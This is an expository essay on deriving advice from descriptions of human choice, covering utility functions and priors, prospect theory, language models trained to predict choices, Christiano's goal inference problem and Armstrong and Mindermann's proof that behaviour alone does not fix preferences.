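# From describing how people choose to advising them how to choose: the derivation problem and the case for a utility function with a prior

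## The question and the terms it uses

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are uncertain what will follow from their options. Economists, psychologists, statisticians and philosophers work on it with different aims. A psychologist may learn to predict who will buy travel insurance without being able to tell a customer whether it is worth buying. Doctors, financial advisers and officials who design pension schemes need to give people advice. The derivation problem is how to get from what they know about how a person chooses now to a claim about which of those choices the person should change. One long-standing proposal is that the result should take the form of a utility function, which scores outcomes by how strongly the person prefers them, and a prior, which is the set of probabilities the person starts from before seeing the evidence.

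### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive models

The usual contrast is between "is" and "ought". Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), added a third term because they wanted to help real people and found that much of that work fitted neither category. They judge each kind of model by a different test. A descriptive model has to match the choices people make. A normative model has to offer an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, as made by an imagined agent with no anxieties or regrets and no trouble with arithmetic. A prescriptive model has to help an actual person decide better. Suppose people sometimes choose one gamble over another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize, and a better chance of reaching some. A descriptive theorist would try to explain this behaviour. A normative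 theory that allowed it would be a bad one, and a prescriptive analyst would look for ways to help people stop.

A textbook example in *Preferences and Utility* shows how the three kinds of model differ. Andy and Bobbie have two jobs to share out. Job A pays $10,000 more, while job B comes with an extra day of holiday each month. Neither minds which job they get, so they toss a coin, and Andy takes A and Bobbie takes B. Then the company offers them a $500 bonus to swap.

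Andy and Bobbie will probably refuse to swap. According to prospect theory, a descriptive account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes relative to their current position and feel losses more strongly than gains. Andy now thinks about losing $10,000 and Bobbie about losing twelve days off, and $500 doesn't make up for either loss. By the normative standard of expected utility, both should accept, because they were indifferent between the jobs and would gain $500 by swapping.

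What a friend should tell Andy depends on how long his reluctance would last. If it would wear off within a week of the swap, he is turning down $500 for nothing, and the friend should tell him so. If he would mind the lower salary for years, his reluctance is a fair forecast of something that matters to him, which the calculation in favor of swapping left out. The prediction that Andy will refuse is equally accurate in both cases.

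Fischhoff (2010), in *Judgment and decision making*, defines normative analysis as identifying the best courses of action given the decision maker's values. In Andy's case, the difficulty lies in taking those values as given. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) observed that once an observer grants that behaviour is goal-directed, it is reasonable to think some ways of reaching the goal are better than others, for example because they take less time or involve fewer errors. That is true, but the observer has to know the goal to compare them. The word "rational" doesn't identify the goal either, since, as Blume and Easley (2007) remark in *Rationality*, no two economists share a definition of it.

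### How a utility function and a prior produce advice

A person prefers one option to another when they rank it higher, all things considered. A utility function turns these rankings into numbers. *Utility functions*, a reference entry on LessWrong (a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence), defines the term so that a person always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

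Utilities are different from sums of money. *Underpinnings of Loss Function* (2009), a set of statistics slides from the University of British Columbia, illustrates this with an old puzzle. A casino flips a fair coin until it lands tails and pays 2^N dollars, where N is the number of flips. The chance that the game lasts exactly N flips is 1/2^N, so each possible length adds one dollar to the average payout. Because the game has no maximum length, the average payout is infinite. Anyone who cared only about average profit would pay any price to play, but almost nobody would do so. A utility function can account for this reluctance by giving each additional dollar less value than the one before.

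A prior is the set of probabilities that a person gives to the possible states of the world before taking account of the evidence at hand. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising them: multiply the prior probability of each state by the probability of seeing this evidence if that state were the true one, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Expected utility brings the two ingredients together. For an act *a*,

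EU(*a*) = Σ_s P(*s*) u(*a*, *s*)

where *s* runs over the possible states, P(*s*) is the probability of a state, and u(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what happens if the person does *a* and the state is *s*. The advice is to take the act with the highest total.

In an uncertain version of Andy's choice, he holds job A and hears that the company may close his department within the year, while job B is safe. Staying scores 100 if the department survives and 20 if it closes, and swapping scores 80 either way. Andy finds the safe job exactly as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of the outcome worth 100 and a 25% chance of the outcome worth 20, so its score is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80. The score represents this comparison, not an amount of pleasure.

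His prior probability for the closure is 0.2. Staying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, against 80 for the swap, so he should stay.

Then the company freezes hiring. Andy thinks a freeze has a probability of 0.6 if the managers mean to close the department and 0.2 if they do not. The probability of closure given the freeze is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

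and the expected utility of staying falls to about 66. He should swap. His wants have not changed at all.

The advice depends on both the utilities and the prior. A colleague with savings, for whom losing the job would score 60 instead of 20, gets about 83 for staying after the same freeze and should stay. A colleague who shares Andy's utilities but began with a closure probability of only 0.05 should also stay, since the freeze raises it to no more than about 0.14. With Andy's utilities, the advice changes at a closure probability of 0.25, so his adviser may need to know only whether his probability is above or below that figure. Bell and colleagues likewise note that in real consultations a simple break-even calculation is occasionally enough, even though the client cannot settle on an exact number.

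Andy could also decide before the news comes what he will do in each case. A policy lists what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. Andy is waiting for only one observation (freeze or no freeze), so he has four policies to choose from. Always staying scores 84, always swapping scores 80, swapping only after a freeze scores 88, and swapping only if there is no freeze scores 76. The best policy leads to the same choices as the calculation made after the news. The UBC slides present the problem both ways, as choosing an act once the data are in and as choosing a whole rule beforehand, but they use loss, which is utility with the sign reversed.

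### Four conditions on preferences

Theorists derive both the utilities and the prior in the formula from axioms, which are conditions on what a person prefers. The derivation relies mainly on four of these axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one of them or finds them equally good. Suppose someone is choosing between a job near their ageing parents and a better one abroad. If they find the jobs equally good, adding $500 to either offer should make them prefer it. If they still cannot choose, they did not find the jobs equally good, and their preferences are incomplete. Bell and colleagues, who use expected utility in their own practice, call it "mind boggling" to assume that people can always make up their minds coherently about complicated options.

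Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Bell and colleagues apply it to a Mr Johnson, who cannot decide between A and C because they differ in too many ways. His analyst invents an option B that Johnson can easily rank below A and above C. If Johnson accepts transitivity, he must then prefer A to C. Bell and colleagues ask whether the analyst could have invented another option, D, that led him just as comfortably to C, and they recommend trying to find one.

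Independence concerns gambles with known chances. If a person prefers one prize to another, mixing each with the same third prize in the same proportion should not reverse the preference. Someone who prefers a weekend in Rome to one in Paris should also prefer a raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance of Rome to a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of Paris, if losing tickets in both raffles win nothing.

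The sure-thing principle applies the same idea to states of the world. If two acts lead to the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them. Bell and colleagues give an example from a study in which the physician Barbara McNeil and others asked people to imagine having lung cancer. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 10 die during it and 38 are alive after five years. Nobody dies during treatment B, but only 26 are alive after five years. When the researchers gave the figures as deaths, 61% of people chose B, compared with 37% when they gave the same figures as survivals. Someone who notices that the wording affects her choice might well want help choosing.

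Bell and colleagues imagine a Ms Jones in that position. An urn holds 100 balls, each marked with two fates, one for A and one for B, so that the totals match the medical figures. The fates can be arranged so that 78 balls carry the same fate for both options, and the sure-thing principle lets her ignore those balls. On the remaining 22, A means 10 deaths in treatment and 12 survivals beyond five years, while B means one death within the first year and 21 deaths between the first year and the fifth. The comparison can be simplified in B's favour by treating B as a certainty of living between one and five years, and A as an even chance of dying in treatment or living longer than five. Ms Jones would still prefer A, so she should choose A on the 22 balls, and therefore on all 100.

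She may not feel helped. Bell and colleagues have her ask whether, after drawing a ball under A, she would learn what she would have got under B. If so, regret is part of what she faces, and the 78 balls were not all she could safely ignore. Bell and colleagues do not decide whether regret should count.

### An exchange in 2009

In June 2009 a LessWrong user called taw opened a thread titled "Post Your Utility Function". taw had tried to write one by listing things worth wanting and giving each a number of points. But taw often answered no both to "If I had X, would I take Y instead?" and to the same question with X and Y swapped. Things within one area of life were fairly easy to compare, but things from different areas mostly were not. taw settled on some vague numbers anyway. Two months later, some areas had gone very well, others had gone nowhere, and the numbers seemed completely wrong.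 One possible conclusion, taw wrote, was that utility functions are a bad match for human preferences.

This was one person's informal trial, and the pairs of noes have at least two explanations. The options may have been incomparable, in which case completeness fails. Or, as a commenter suggested, taw may, like Andy, have valued each thing more after getting it. *utility functions* nevertheless cites the thread as a sign that even people who are strongly interested in the idea can barely begin to state their own function.

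Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, conceded that utility functions might describe people badly, but asked how, in prescriptive terms, one could "help" someone without a utility function.

One commenter answered that preferences are enough, provided they are complete and transitive. If a person can choose between A and B, and their ranking stays consistent when C is added, then offering C either helps them or does no harm. That holds as long as the person does the choosing. A doctor choosing for an unconscious patient, between risky treatments the patient never considered, needs something that extends to new cases, as scores combined with probabilities do.

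Another commenter objected that helping people just is deriving a prescription from a description, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to lie about other people's desires to satisfy them more easily. The reply was that the derivation is not trivial. A simple utility function may describe people well enough in a simple economic model, but it is then not a valid basis for an accurate prescriptive model. It is also hard to extract any criterion of improvement from an accurate description of human behaviour. If somebody constructed such a criterion, a utility function plus a prior seemed a reasonable format for it. The objector, who had already called utility functions very different in spirit from the reality, answered that they therefore disagreed about the format.

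### Derivation and format

That exchange involves two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether anyone can derive a claim about which choices would be improvements from an accurate description of a person's choices. The second is whether such a claim should take the form of a utility function and a prior.

The commenter who defended the format in 2009 doubted the derivation, and Bell and colleagues had held a similar pair of views two decades earlier. They call it a "Platonic myth" that utilities and probabilities lie ready-made in a person's mind. In their account, the analyst and the client build them by trying out simple hypothetical choices and removing inconsistencies one at a time, and applying the result to a real decision then takes "a leap of faith". A later LessWrong post written in answer to Yudkowsky's question, *[Altruist Support] How to determine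 your utility function*, goes further and rejects behaviour as evidence. A function that fitted a person's current choices would make that person perfectly rational already, so the post tells readers to ask instead which outcomes would be good news. The post's own attempt lists life, happiness, fun, beauty and the avoidance of human extinction, but it puts no figure on any of them, so Andy could not have used it to decide what to do about his job.

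The opposite combination is also possible. A nurse who sees a patient misread the dose on a label can be quite sure, without a scale of utilities, that the patient has made a mistake. *Against utility functions*, also on LessWrong, similarly argues that for humans in general, "good", "better" and "the best" probably express what we need well enough.

The format still affects how hard the derivation will be, because it determines how much the adviser has to find out. The nurse needs one fact about what the patient wants before telling the patient to read the label again. Andy's adviser needed three utilities, a prior and two further probabilities to answer one question about whether to swap jobs.

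## What an accurate description of choice says and what it leaves out

Prospect theory, which predicts that Andy will refuse to swap jobs, has a version precise enough to calculate with. This makes it a good test of how much an accurate description of choice can help an adviser.

### Prospect theory in numbers

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) splits a choice into two phases. First the person frames the choice, which includes settling what counts as a gain or a loss. Then the person values each option and takes the one with the highest value. The formulas cover only the second phase, because no formal theory of framing existed.

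The value of gaining or losing an amount of money *x* is

v(*x*) = *x*^0.88 if *x* is a gain

v(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 if *x* is a loss, written as a negative number

The exponent makes each extra dollar count a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as a gain of the same size.

The same outcome can be a gain for one person and a loss for another. *Prospect Theory*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, compares Anthony, who has $1 million, with Betty, who has $4 million. Each can either own $2 million for certain or take an even chance of owning $1 million or $4 million. If they have the same utility function for wealth, expected utility theory predicts that they will make the same choice. Prospect theory predicts that Anthony will take the certain $2 million, which is a gain for him, and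 that Betty will gamble to avoid a certain loss.

A second formula turns the probability *p* of an outcome into a decision weight:

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, and a 99% chance gets about 0.91. For a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, the total is the sum of each value times its weight.

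The figures are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed them a gamble beside a list of certain sums, and they marked the sums they preferred to the gamble. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payout. Individual answers were noisy. When students valued the same gamble in different sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. Later estimates also have a weakness. Harrison and Swarthout (2016) point out in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that much of the literature estimates only some of the parameters or borrows them from earlier studies.

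### One bet, opposite advice

Suppose someone offers a woman a bet on a fair coin. She wins $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails, so the average gain is $25. If we ignore the curvature and take the probabilities at face value, prospect theory gives the bet a value of

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = 75 − 112.5 = −37.5

Not betting has a value of zero, so she refuses. Under the full formulas, the bet has a value of about −24, so she still refuses. Tversky and Kahneman's students would have refused too, since the median student wanted a prize of about $202 before accepting an even chance of losing $100.

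Even if the description is right about her, the right advice depends on whether her later feelings would match the 2.25, as it did with Andy's reluctance to swap.

If they would, the weight is a taste, so −37.5 is a fair estimate of what the bet is worth to her, and a friend who talked her into it would harm her.

If a dollar lost would soon matter to her exactly as much as a dollar won, the weight is a mistake. Then the bet is worth 75 − 50 = 25, and her friend should encourage her to take it.

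Mixtures are possible too. If *k* is the weight that losses deserve by her own standards, the bet is worth 75 − 50*k*, which is positive when *k* is below 1.5. The friend needs to know whether *k* is above or below 1.5, but her choices reveal only the weight she acts on, which is 2.25, and measuring that weight more precisely would not help.

### Descriptions learned from data

Since 2021 researchers have used computers to learn descriptions of choice from very large sets of human decisions. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. They wrote theories of choice as neural networks, programs with many numbers that a computer adjusts to fit the data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports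 that the network picked up regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. The network recovered the S-shaped value curve of prospect theory and showed that the value people put on an outcome depends on its context. The remaining gains in accuracy look small. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search for formulas on the same data, which found one that was 82.4% accurate, against 82.33% for the network version of prospect theory.

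*SimBench* (2025) reproduces one of the problems that Peterson and colleagues put to 14,711 online workers in the United States. Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 otherwise. Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. The researchers paid a tenth of the winnings as a bonus and deducted nothing for a loss, so a worker who picked B gave up about 36 cents on average. Some workers may have picked B because they wanted a sure bonus, and others because they overlooked that they would not have to pay the $1 loss. A model trained on these data estimates how many people will pick B but does not distinguish between these reasons.

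Centaur covers far more than gambles. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text), and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They scored the model only on the words that stood for a participant's response, so only better predictions of what the person did next improved its score.

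The researchers set aside a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored the model by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. They also tested the model on experiments that differed from the training data: a familiar task with a new story, a slot-machine game with three machines, and logic problems.

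| Test | Centaur | Llama before the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

On new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models, prospect theory among them, in all but one experiment.

Critics doubt that Centaur reads the experiments as people do. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur still predicted human choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, whereas a model that followed the instructions would have output J. On two of the tasks, it still did better when given only the list of past choices. It predicted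 best with the original text, however, so it was making some use of the rest of the text.

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. When the researchers blanked out what the participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so a record of past choices cannot have been enough for them. But on experiments outside the collection, only three of the fourteen beat the best general language model in the study that had not been trained on this data.

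Predicting the next choice is also easier than producing a whole series of choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a model that always predicts people will repeat their last choice. Such a model is right most of the time, but when it plays the game itself, it never switches. They had Centaur play a game in which the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through. People switch after a few turns, but in some runs Centaur never did. In another game, people try the less familiar machine more often when they have six turns left than when they have one, and Centaur failed to reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in that game, but they compared overall measures, whereas Namazova and colleagues followed the choices turn by turn.

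Newer versions of Centaur may do better. According to *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), recent versions produce output that is often hard to tell from human data, and they can take account of a person's age, gender and questionnaire scores. The paper still calls for regular checks against real people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares Centaur with two other models, Socrates, which was trained on social surveys, and OSim, which was trained on conversation and role-play. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Centaur simulated 25 participants in each experiment. AI agents built theories from the simulated choices, and the researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with human participants.

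Suppose one of these systems eventually predicts people as well as anything could. It might give a 90% probability that the woman with the coin bet refuses, dropping to 70% if she has just won something. Neither figure implies that refusing is a mistake.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) seems to be an exception. It describes models that reason in words before they predict a choice. Their reasoning mentions prospect theory most often, but it also mentions "anchoring bias" and "gambling fallacy", which sound like verdicts that the person made a mistake. The researchers list these as mechanisms that seemed to help the models predict choices. A label can help with prediction whether or not the person made a mistake. For example, "loss aversion" would help to predict the woman's refusal equally well if it were a taste.

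### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, isolated the difficulty in a post on the Alignment Forum. He was considering a plan to build machines that watch what people do, infer what they want, and help them get it. He assumed away all the practical obstacles by supposing that we had a lookup table holding a person's complete policy and a computer with no limits. The task is then to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and judged it still wide open.

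The table for the woman with the coin lists "refuse" for the bet. A machine that imitates her perfectly will refuse on her behalf, even if her refusal was a mistake. Researchers usually improve a model by making it more accurate, but Christiano argued that in this case even perfect accuracy leads only to imitation.

To do better than she does, the machine has to depart from the table somewhere. An error model, which describes how her choices differ from those that would serve her aims, determines which lines to discard and which to keep. All of the improvement comes from this model, which is why Christiano called it "the main affair".

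He gave several reasons to think that a good error model will be hard to find. Existing models were very simple. A common one assumes that people choose at random but favour better options, so it would treat the woman's steady refusals as evidence that refusing is good for her. He wrote that people are not rational agents with some noise added. A principled attempt to work out what the human brain is optimising would most likely arrive at something like reproductive success, which is not the answer people want when they seek advice.

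A computer also cannot learn the error model from the data in the usual way, by checking its predictions against what the woman does next, because she refuses whether or not her refusal is a mistake. Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people know what they are trying to do and usually succeed. He did not expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

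A complete policy covers more than bets. It also includes what the woman would say if someone showed her the average gain, or asked her a month later whether she was glad she had refused. These answers are useful evidence about which of her choices she regards as mistakes, but they will not all agree. She might call the refusal silly after an hour with a statistician and wise after an hour with a cousin who lost his house gambling. The table records what she would say after each conversation, but not which conversation should count, so somebody has to decide that.

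A commenter on the post suggested instead that where a person's preference is unclear, one should do whatever leaves that person most able to act for themselves. That rule may be sensible, but it is about how to treat people, and no line of the table supports it over another rule.

### Looking inside the head

Prospect theory and Centaur both relate the options a person faces to the choice they make, without having to reproduce the process in between. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices by language models, treats the parameters of prospect theory as a compact summary of behaviour rather than a definitive mechanism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. So perhaps the missing information lies in the process that produces the choice.

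The psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend proposed decision field theory in 1993 to describe that process. The LessWrong post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* explains it in stages. While the woman considers the coin bet, her attention moves back and forth between heads and tails. Each moment thinking about the $150 adds a little weight to accepting, and each moment thinking about the $100 adds a little to refusing. She chooses when one side reaches a threshold. If she is in a hurry, the threshold is low, and she is more likely to stay with whatever she already has. Earlier experience can also make one side start closer to the threshold.

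An adviser could use the mechanism to distinguish between refusals that look the same in a record of choices. Suppose the woman's attention landed on the loss, and the threshold was so low that she refused before properly considering the prize. Her friend can reasonably ask her to think again. If she considered both outcomes for an hour and still refused, her friend has much less reason to interfere.

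It does so, though, only by assuming that a choice made without considering one of the outcomes is a poor guide to what she wants. Most people would accept this assumption, but it isn't part of decision field theory, which describes the hasty refusal and the careful one with the same equations and different numbers.

Other cases are harder. In decision field theory, both hopes and fears grow stronger as the moment of commitment approaches, and fears usually grow faster. The woman might therefore agree on Monday to place a bet on Friday, then back out when Friday comes. She may have seen the bet clearly on Monday and later lost her nerve, or the loss may have been too remote on Monday for her to take seriously, so that she understood what she had agreed to only by Friday. The mechanism explains both decisions but does not show which one was right.

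The post gives two readings of the whole theory. One is to treat the wandering attention and the thresholds as the limits of a mind without enough computing power, and ask what the person would choose without those limits. The other is to conclude that utility functions are the wrong tool for thinking about people. The post leans towards the second reading, but warns that the theory is probably too simple because it assumes that payoffs never change. One commenter added that a model can match behaviour in a laboratory without its parts corresponding to anything in human reasoning.

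Christiano was also doubtful. He thought it possible that enough progress in cognitive science would yield an answer, but much more likely that it would show the question was not well defined. The woman's friend could then explain very well why she turned the bet down, but would still be unsure whether to try to change her mind.

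## Why the same choices fit opposite aims

Christiano argued informally that a complete record of what a person would do does not determine which of those choices to change. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a mathematical version of this. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their actions. Such programs usually assume that the person chooses well, apart from random mistakes. They asked what a program could infer without that assumption.

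### Planners and rewards

In their model, a person passes through a series of states and in each one takes an action from a fixed list. A state can include everything that has happened so far. The person's policy, π, gives an action for every state.

A reward function R represents the person's aims. It gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p is a rule that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. All the person's skill, bias and carelessness belongs to the planner. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if

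p(R) = π

A compatible pair splits the person's behaviour into aims and a way of pursuing them. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, assume that the observer already knows π completely.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which actions are best. And an observer who watches someone choose perfectly in one environment may still have questions about what that person wants, which watching them in other environments could settle. But if the person may be choosing badly, even watching them in every environment may not be enough.

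The basic theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This means that any behaviour is compatible with any aims. To prove the theorem, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves the related result that every system can be interpreted as if it had both beliefs and desires, although the interpretation may be trivial. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance.

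Armstrong and Mindermann build three decompositions that work for any policy. They call them degenerate, because each puts all the information about the person into one half of the pair. Here they are for the woman who refuses the coin bet:

| Planner | Reward for refusing | Reward for accepting | Advice that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | None, since nothing matters to her |
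| Take the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Keep refusing |
| Take the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Accept |

For a longer policy, the second row gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann call its planner "greedy" because it maximizes only the immediate reward. On this reading, the person never makes a mistake. The third row reverses both the rewards and the planner, which leaves the choices the same but implies that the person does the worst possible thing every time.

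The same reversal works for any decomposition, including a sensible one. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. However detailed and convincing a psychologist's account of what the woman wants and where she goes wrong, an account with the opposite wants fits her choices equally well.

### The cost of guessing wrong

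Suppose a friend has to choose on the woman's behalf, knowing her policy but not her aims. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best total reward anyone could expect to get and the total that this policy can expect. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy the friend adopts, the friend's regret is at least half the maximum possible for some aims she might have.

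Suppose the largest possible regret occurs under a reward function R. The friend's policy could be judged by R or by its negative, −R, and its reward under −R is the negative of its reward under R. Its two regrets therefore add up to the difference between the best and worst results under R, so at least one of them must be half that difference or more.

Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so a wrong choice on a single bet can leave the woman at most 2 worse off. If the friend always refuses, the woman may lose that much, because accepting might be worth 1 to her and refusing −1. If the friend tosses a coin to decide, the woman's expected loss is at most 1, and no other method has a better worst case.

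This bound covers every reward function, including absurd ones. A friend who thinks the woman is much more likely to want money than to want to lose it can do better than a coin toss. The theorem shows only that the friend did not get this opinion from the woman's choices alone.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists also deal with evidence that fits many explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists usually prefer a simple one. In machine learning, the same preference gets around most "no free lunch" theorems, the kind of result Armstrong and Mindermann proved. More surprisingly, they also argue that a preference for simplicity does not help here.

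The complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. The argument has three steps.

A very short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair by applying p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

Each degenerate pair can be derived from the policy with another very short program. For the greedy pair, the program assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then searches for the highest number. In most programming languages, this search is a loop with a comparison inside it.

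Putting these together, for every pair (p, R) that fits the person's behaviour,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. This holds even when (p, R) is the simplest pair of all, so the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest. Reversing a pair also takes only a short program, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for "reasonable" programming languages, meaning those that can express the conversions briefly. Someone could rig a language so that the single character 0 stood for the sensible pair and every other pair needed a huge program. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, but it would be odd to rely on a language with the answer built in.

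The proof puts the degenerate pairs near the top of the list, but the constant leaves a little doubt about the exact order. A standard way to favour simple explanations is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra binary digit in its program, so a difference of only ten digits changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. The theorem also doesn't determine whether the sensible pair is shorter than its reverse. The sensible pair needs no minus signs, but that may not make it shorter, because a program that looks for the lowest number is as easy to write as one that looks for the highest.

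Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. The greedy pair looks slow to run, since it has to run the policy once for every action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner able to read the reward function's program could find the policy inside it and run it directly, which removes most of the delay. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the rewards alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could still divide the states into two groups and use one degenerate pair for each.

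### Is the sensible explanation complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible decomposition, meaning one that matches human judgements about when people are being rational, is far more complex than the simplest ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against the right answer. Defining "sensible" precisely would already solve most of the problem.

One of their reasons is that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the size of this effect for each product and each person.

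They also argue that these figures are not already in the policy, because people who look at the same behaviour judge it differently. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition that takes one side in such disagreements contains information about the judge as well as the person judged. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

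None of this is decisive, because hundreds of biases might follow from a few facts about memory and attention. Astronomers disagreed about the motions of the planets for centuries before Newton found a short law for them. But the problem remains even if the conjecture is false. The sensible pair would then be near the top of the list, but so would its reverse and the three degenerate pairs, so simplicity still wouldn't single it out.

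### Choices that go in a circle

A psychologist would not propose the planners in these proofs, but Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, found a similar ambiguity in models that economists take seriously. Their example has three options, say three lunches. A woman picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, and she picks x when all three are available. No single ranking can explain these choices, because the pairwise ones form a cycle.

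They consider three models of how she might be choosing:

- In shortlisting, she eliminates some options by one comparison, then chooses from the rest by another. For example, she drops z whenever y is available, and otherwise prefers z to x and x to y.
- In limited attention, she has a fixed ranking and takes the best option she notices. If she overlooks an option, removing it from the menu does not change what she notices.
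- In overwhelming choice, she also takes the best option she notices, but long menus may hide things from her. Anything she notices on a long menu, she also notices on a shorter one.

Akgün and Gerasimou list every version of each model that fits the four choices. There are 12 for shortlisting, 11 for limited attention and 6 for overwhelming choice. The table below compares one limited-attention version with one overwhelming-choice version that has exactly the opposite ranking.

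| Menu | She chooses | What she notices if she ranks x first, then y, then z | What she notices if she ranks z first, then y, then x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | x, y | x |
| y, z | y | y, z | y |
| x, z | z | z | x, z |
| x, y, z | x | x, y, z | x |

If she ranks x first, her only mistake was to take z from {x, z}, where she overlooked x. If she ranks z first, that was the only choice she got right. Each of the four choices is right under one explanation and wrong under the other, so an adviser who relied on one explanation would correct exactly the choices that are right under the other.

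Settling on one model would not be enough to identify her ranking, because her choices under limited attention also fit ranking z first, then x, then y, provided that she overlooks z whenever y is on the menu.

Akgün and Gerasimou narrow the lists by favouring explanations closer to ordinary rational choice. They drop an explanation if another with the same ranking has the chooser noticing at least as much on every menu and more on some. This leaves three explanations under limited attention and three under overwhelming choice, including both of the explanations in the table. The rule is normative, as Akgün and Gerasimou say, because it credits the chooser with as much attention as her choices allow.

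They then applied the models to two online experiments that Paola Manzini had run with members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose among four knitted dresses, presented in all 11 possible menus of two or more. In the other, 336 people chose among five ponchos, presented in 16 of the 26 possible menus. Everyone received a knitting pattern as a reward. A single ranking explained every choice made by 195 people in the dress experiment and 169 in the poncho experiment, leaving 82 and 167 people whose choices needed another explanation.

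For comparison, Akgün and Gerasimou simulated 10,000 people choosing at random in each experiment. The last column below shows how many explanations remain after the narrowing, for an average person whose choices fit the model perfectly. The shortlisting rows use the strictest version of that model, in which both comparisons are consistent.

| Experiment and model | People who fit | Random choosers who fit | Explanations left per person |
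|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses, limited attention | 91% | 37% | 8 |
| Dresses, overwhelming choice | 62% | 35% | 11 |
| Dresses, shortlisting | 5% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Ponchos, limited attention | 100% | 100% | 79 |
| Ponchos, overwhelming choice | 62% | 21% | 53 |
| Ponchos, shortlisting | 9% | 0.2% | 32 |

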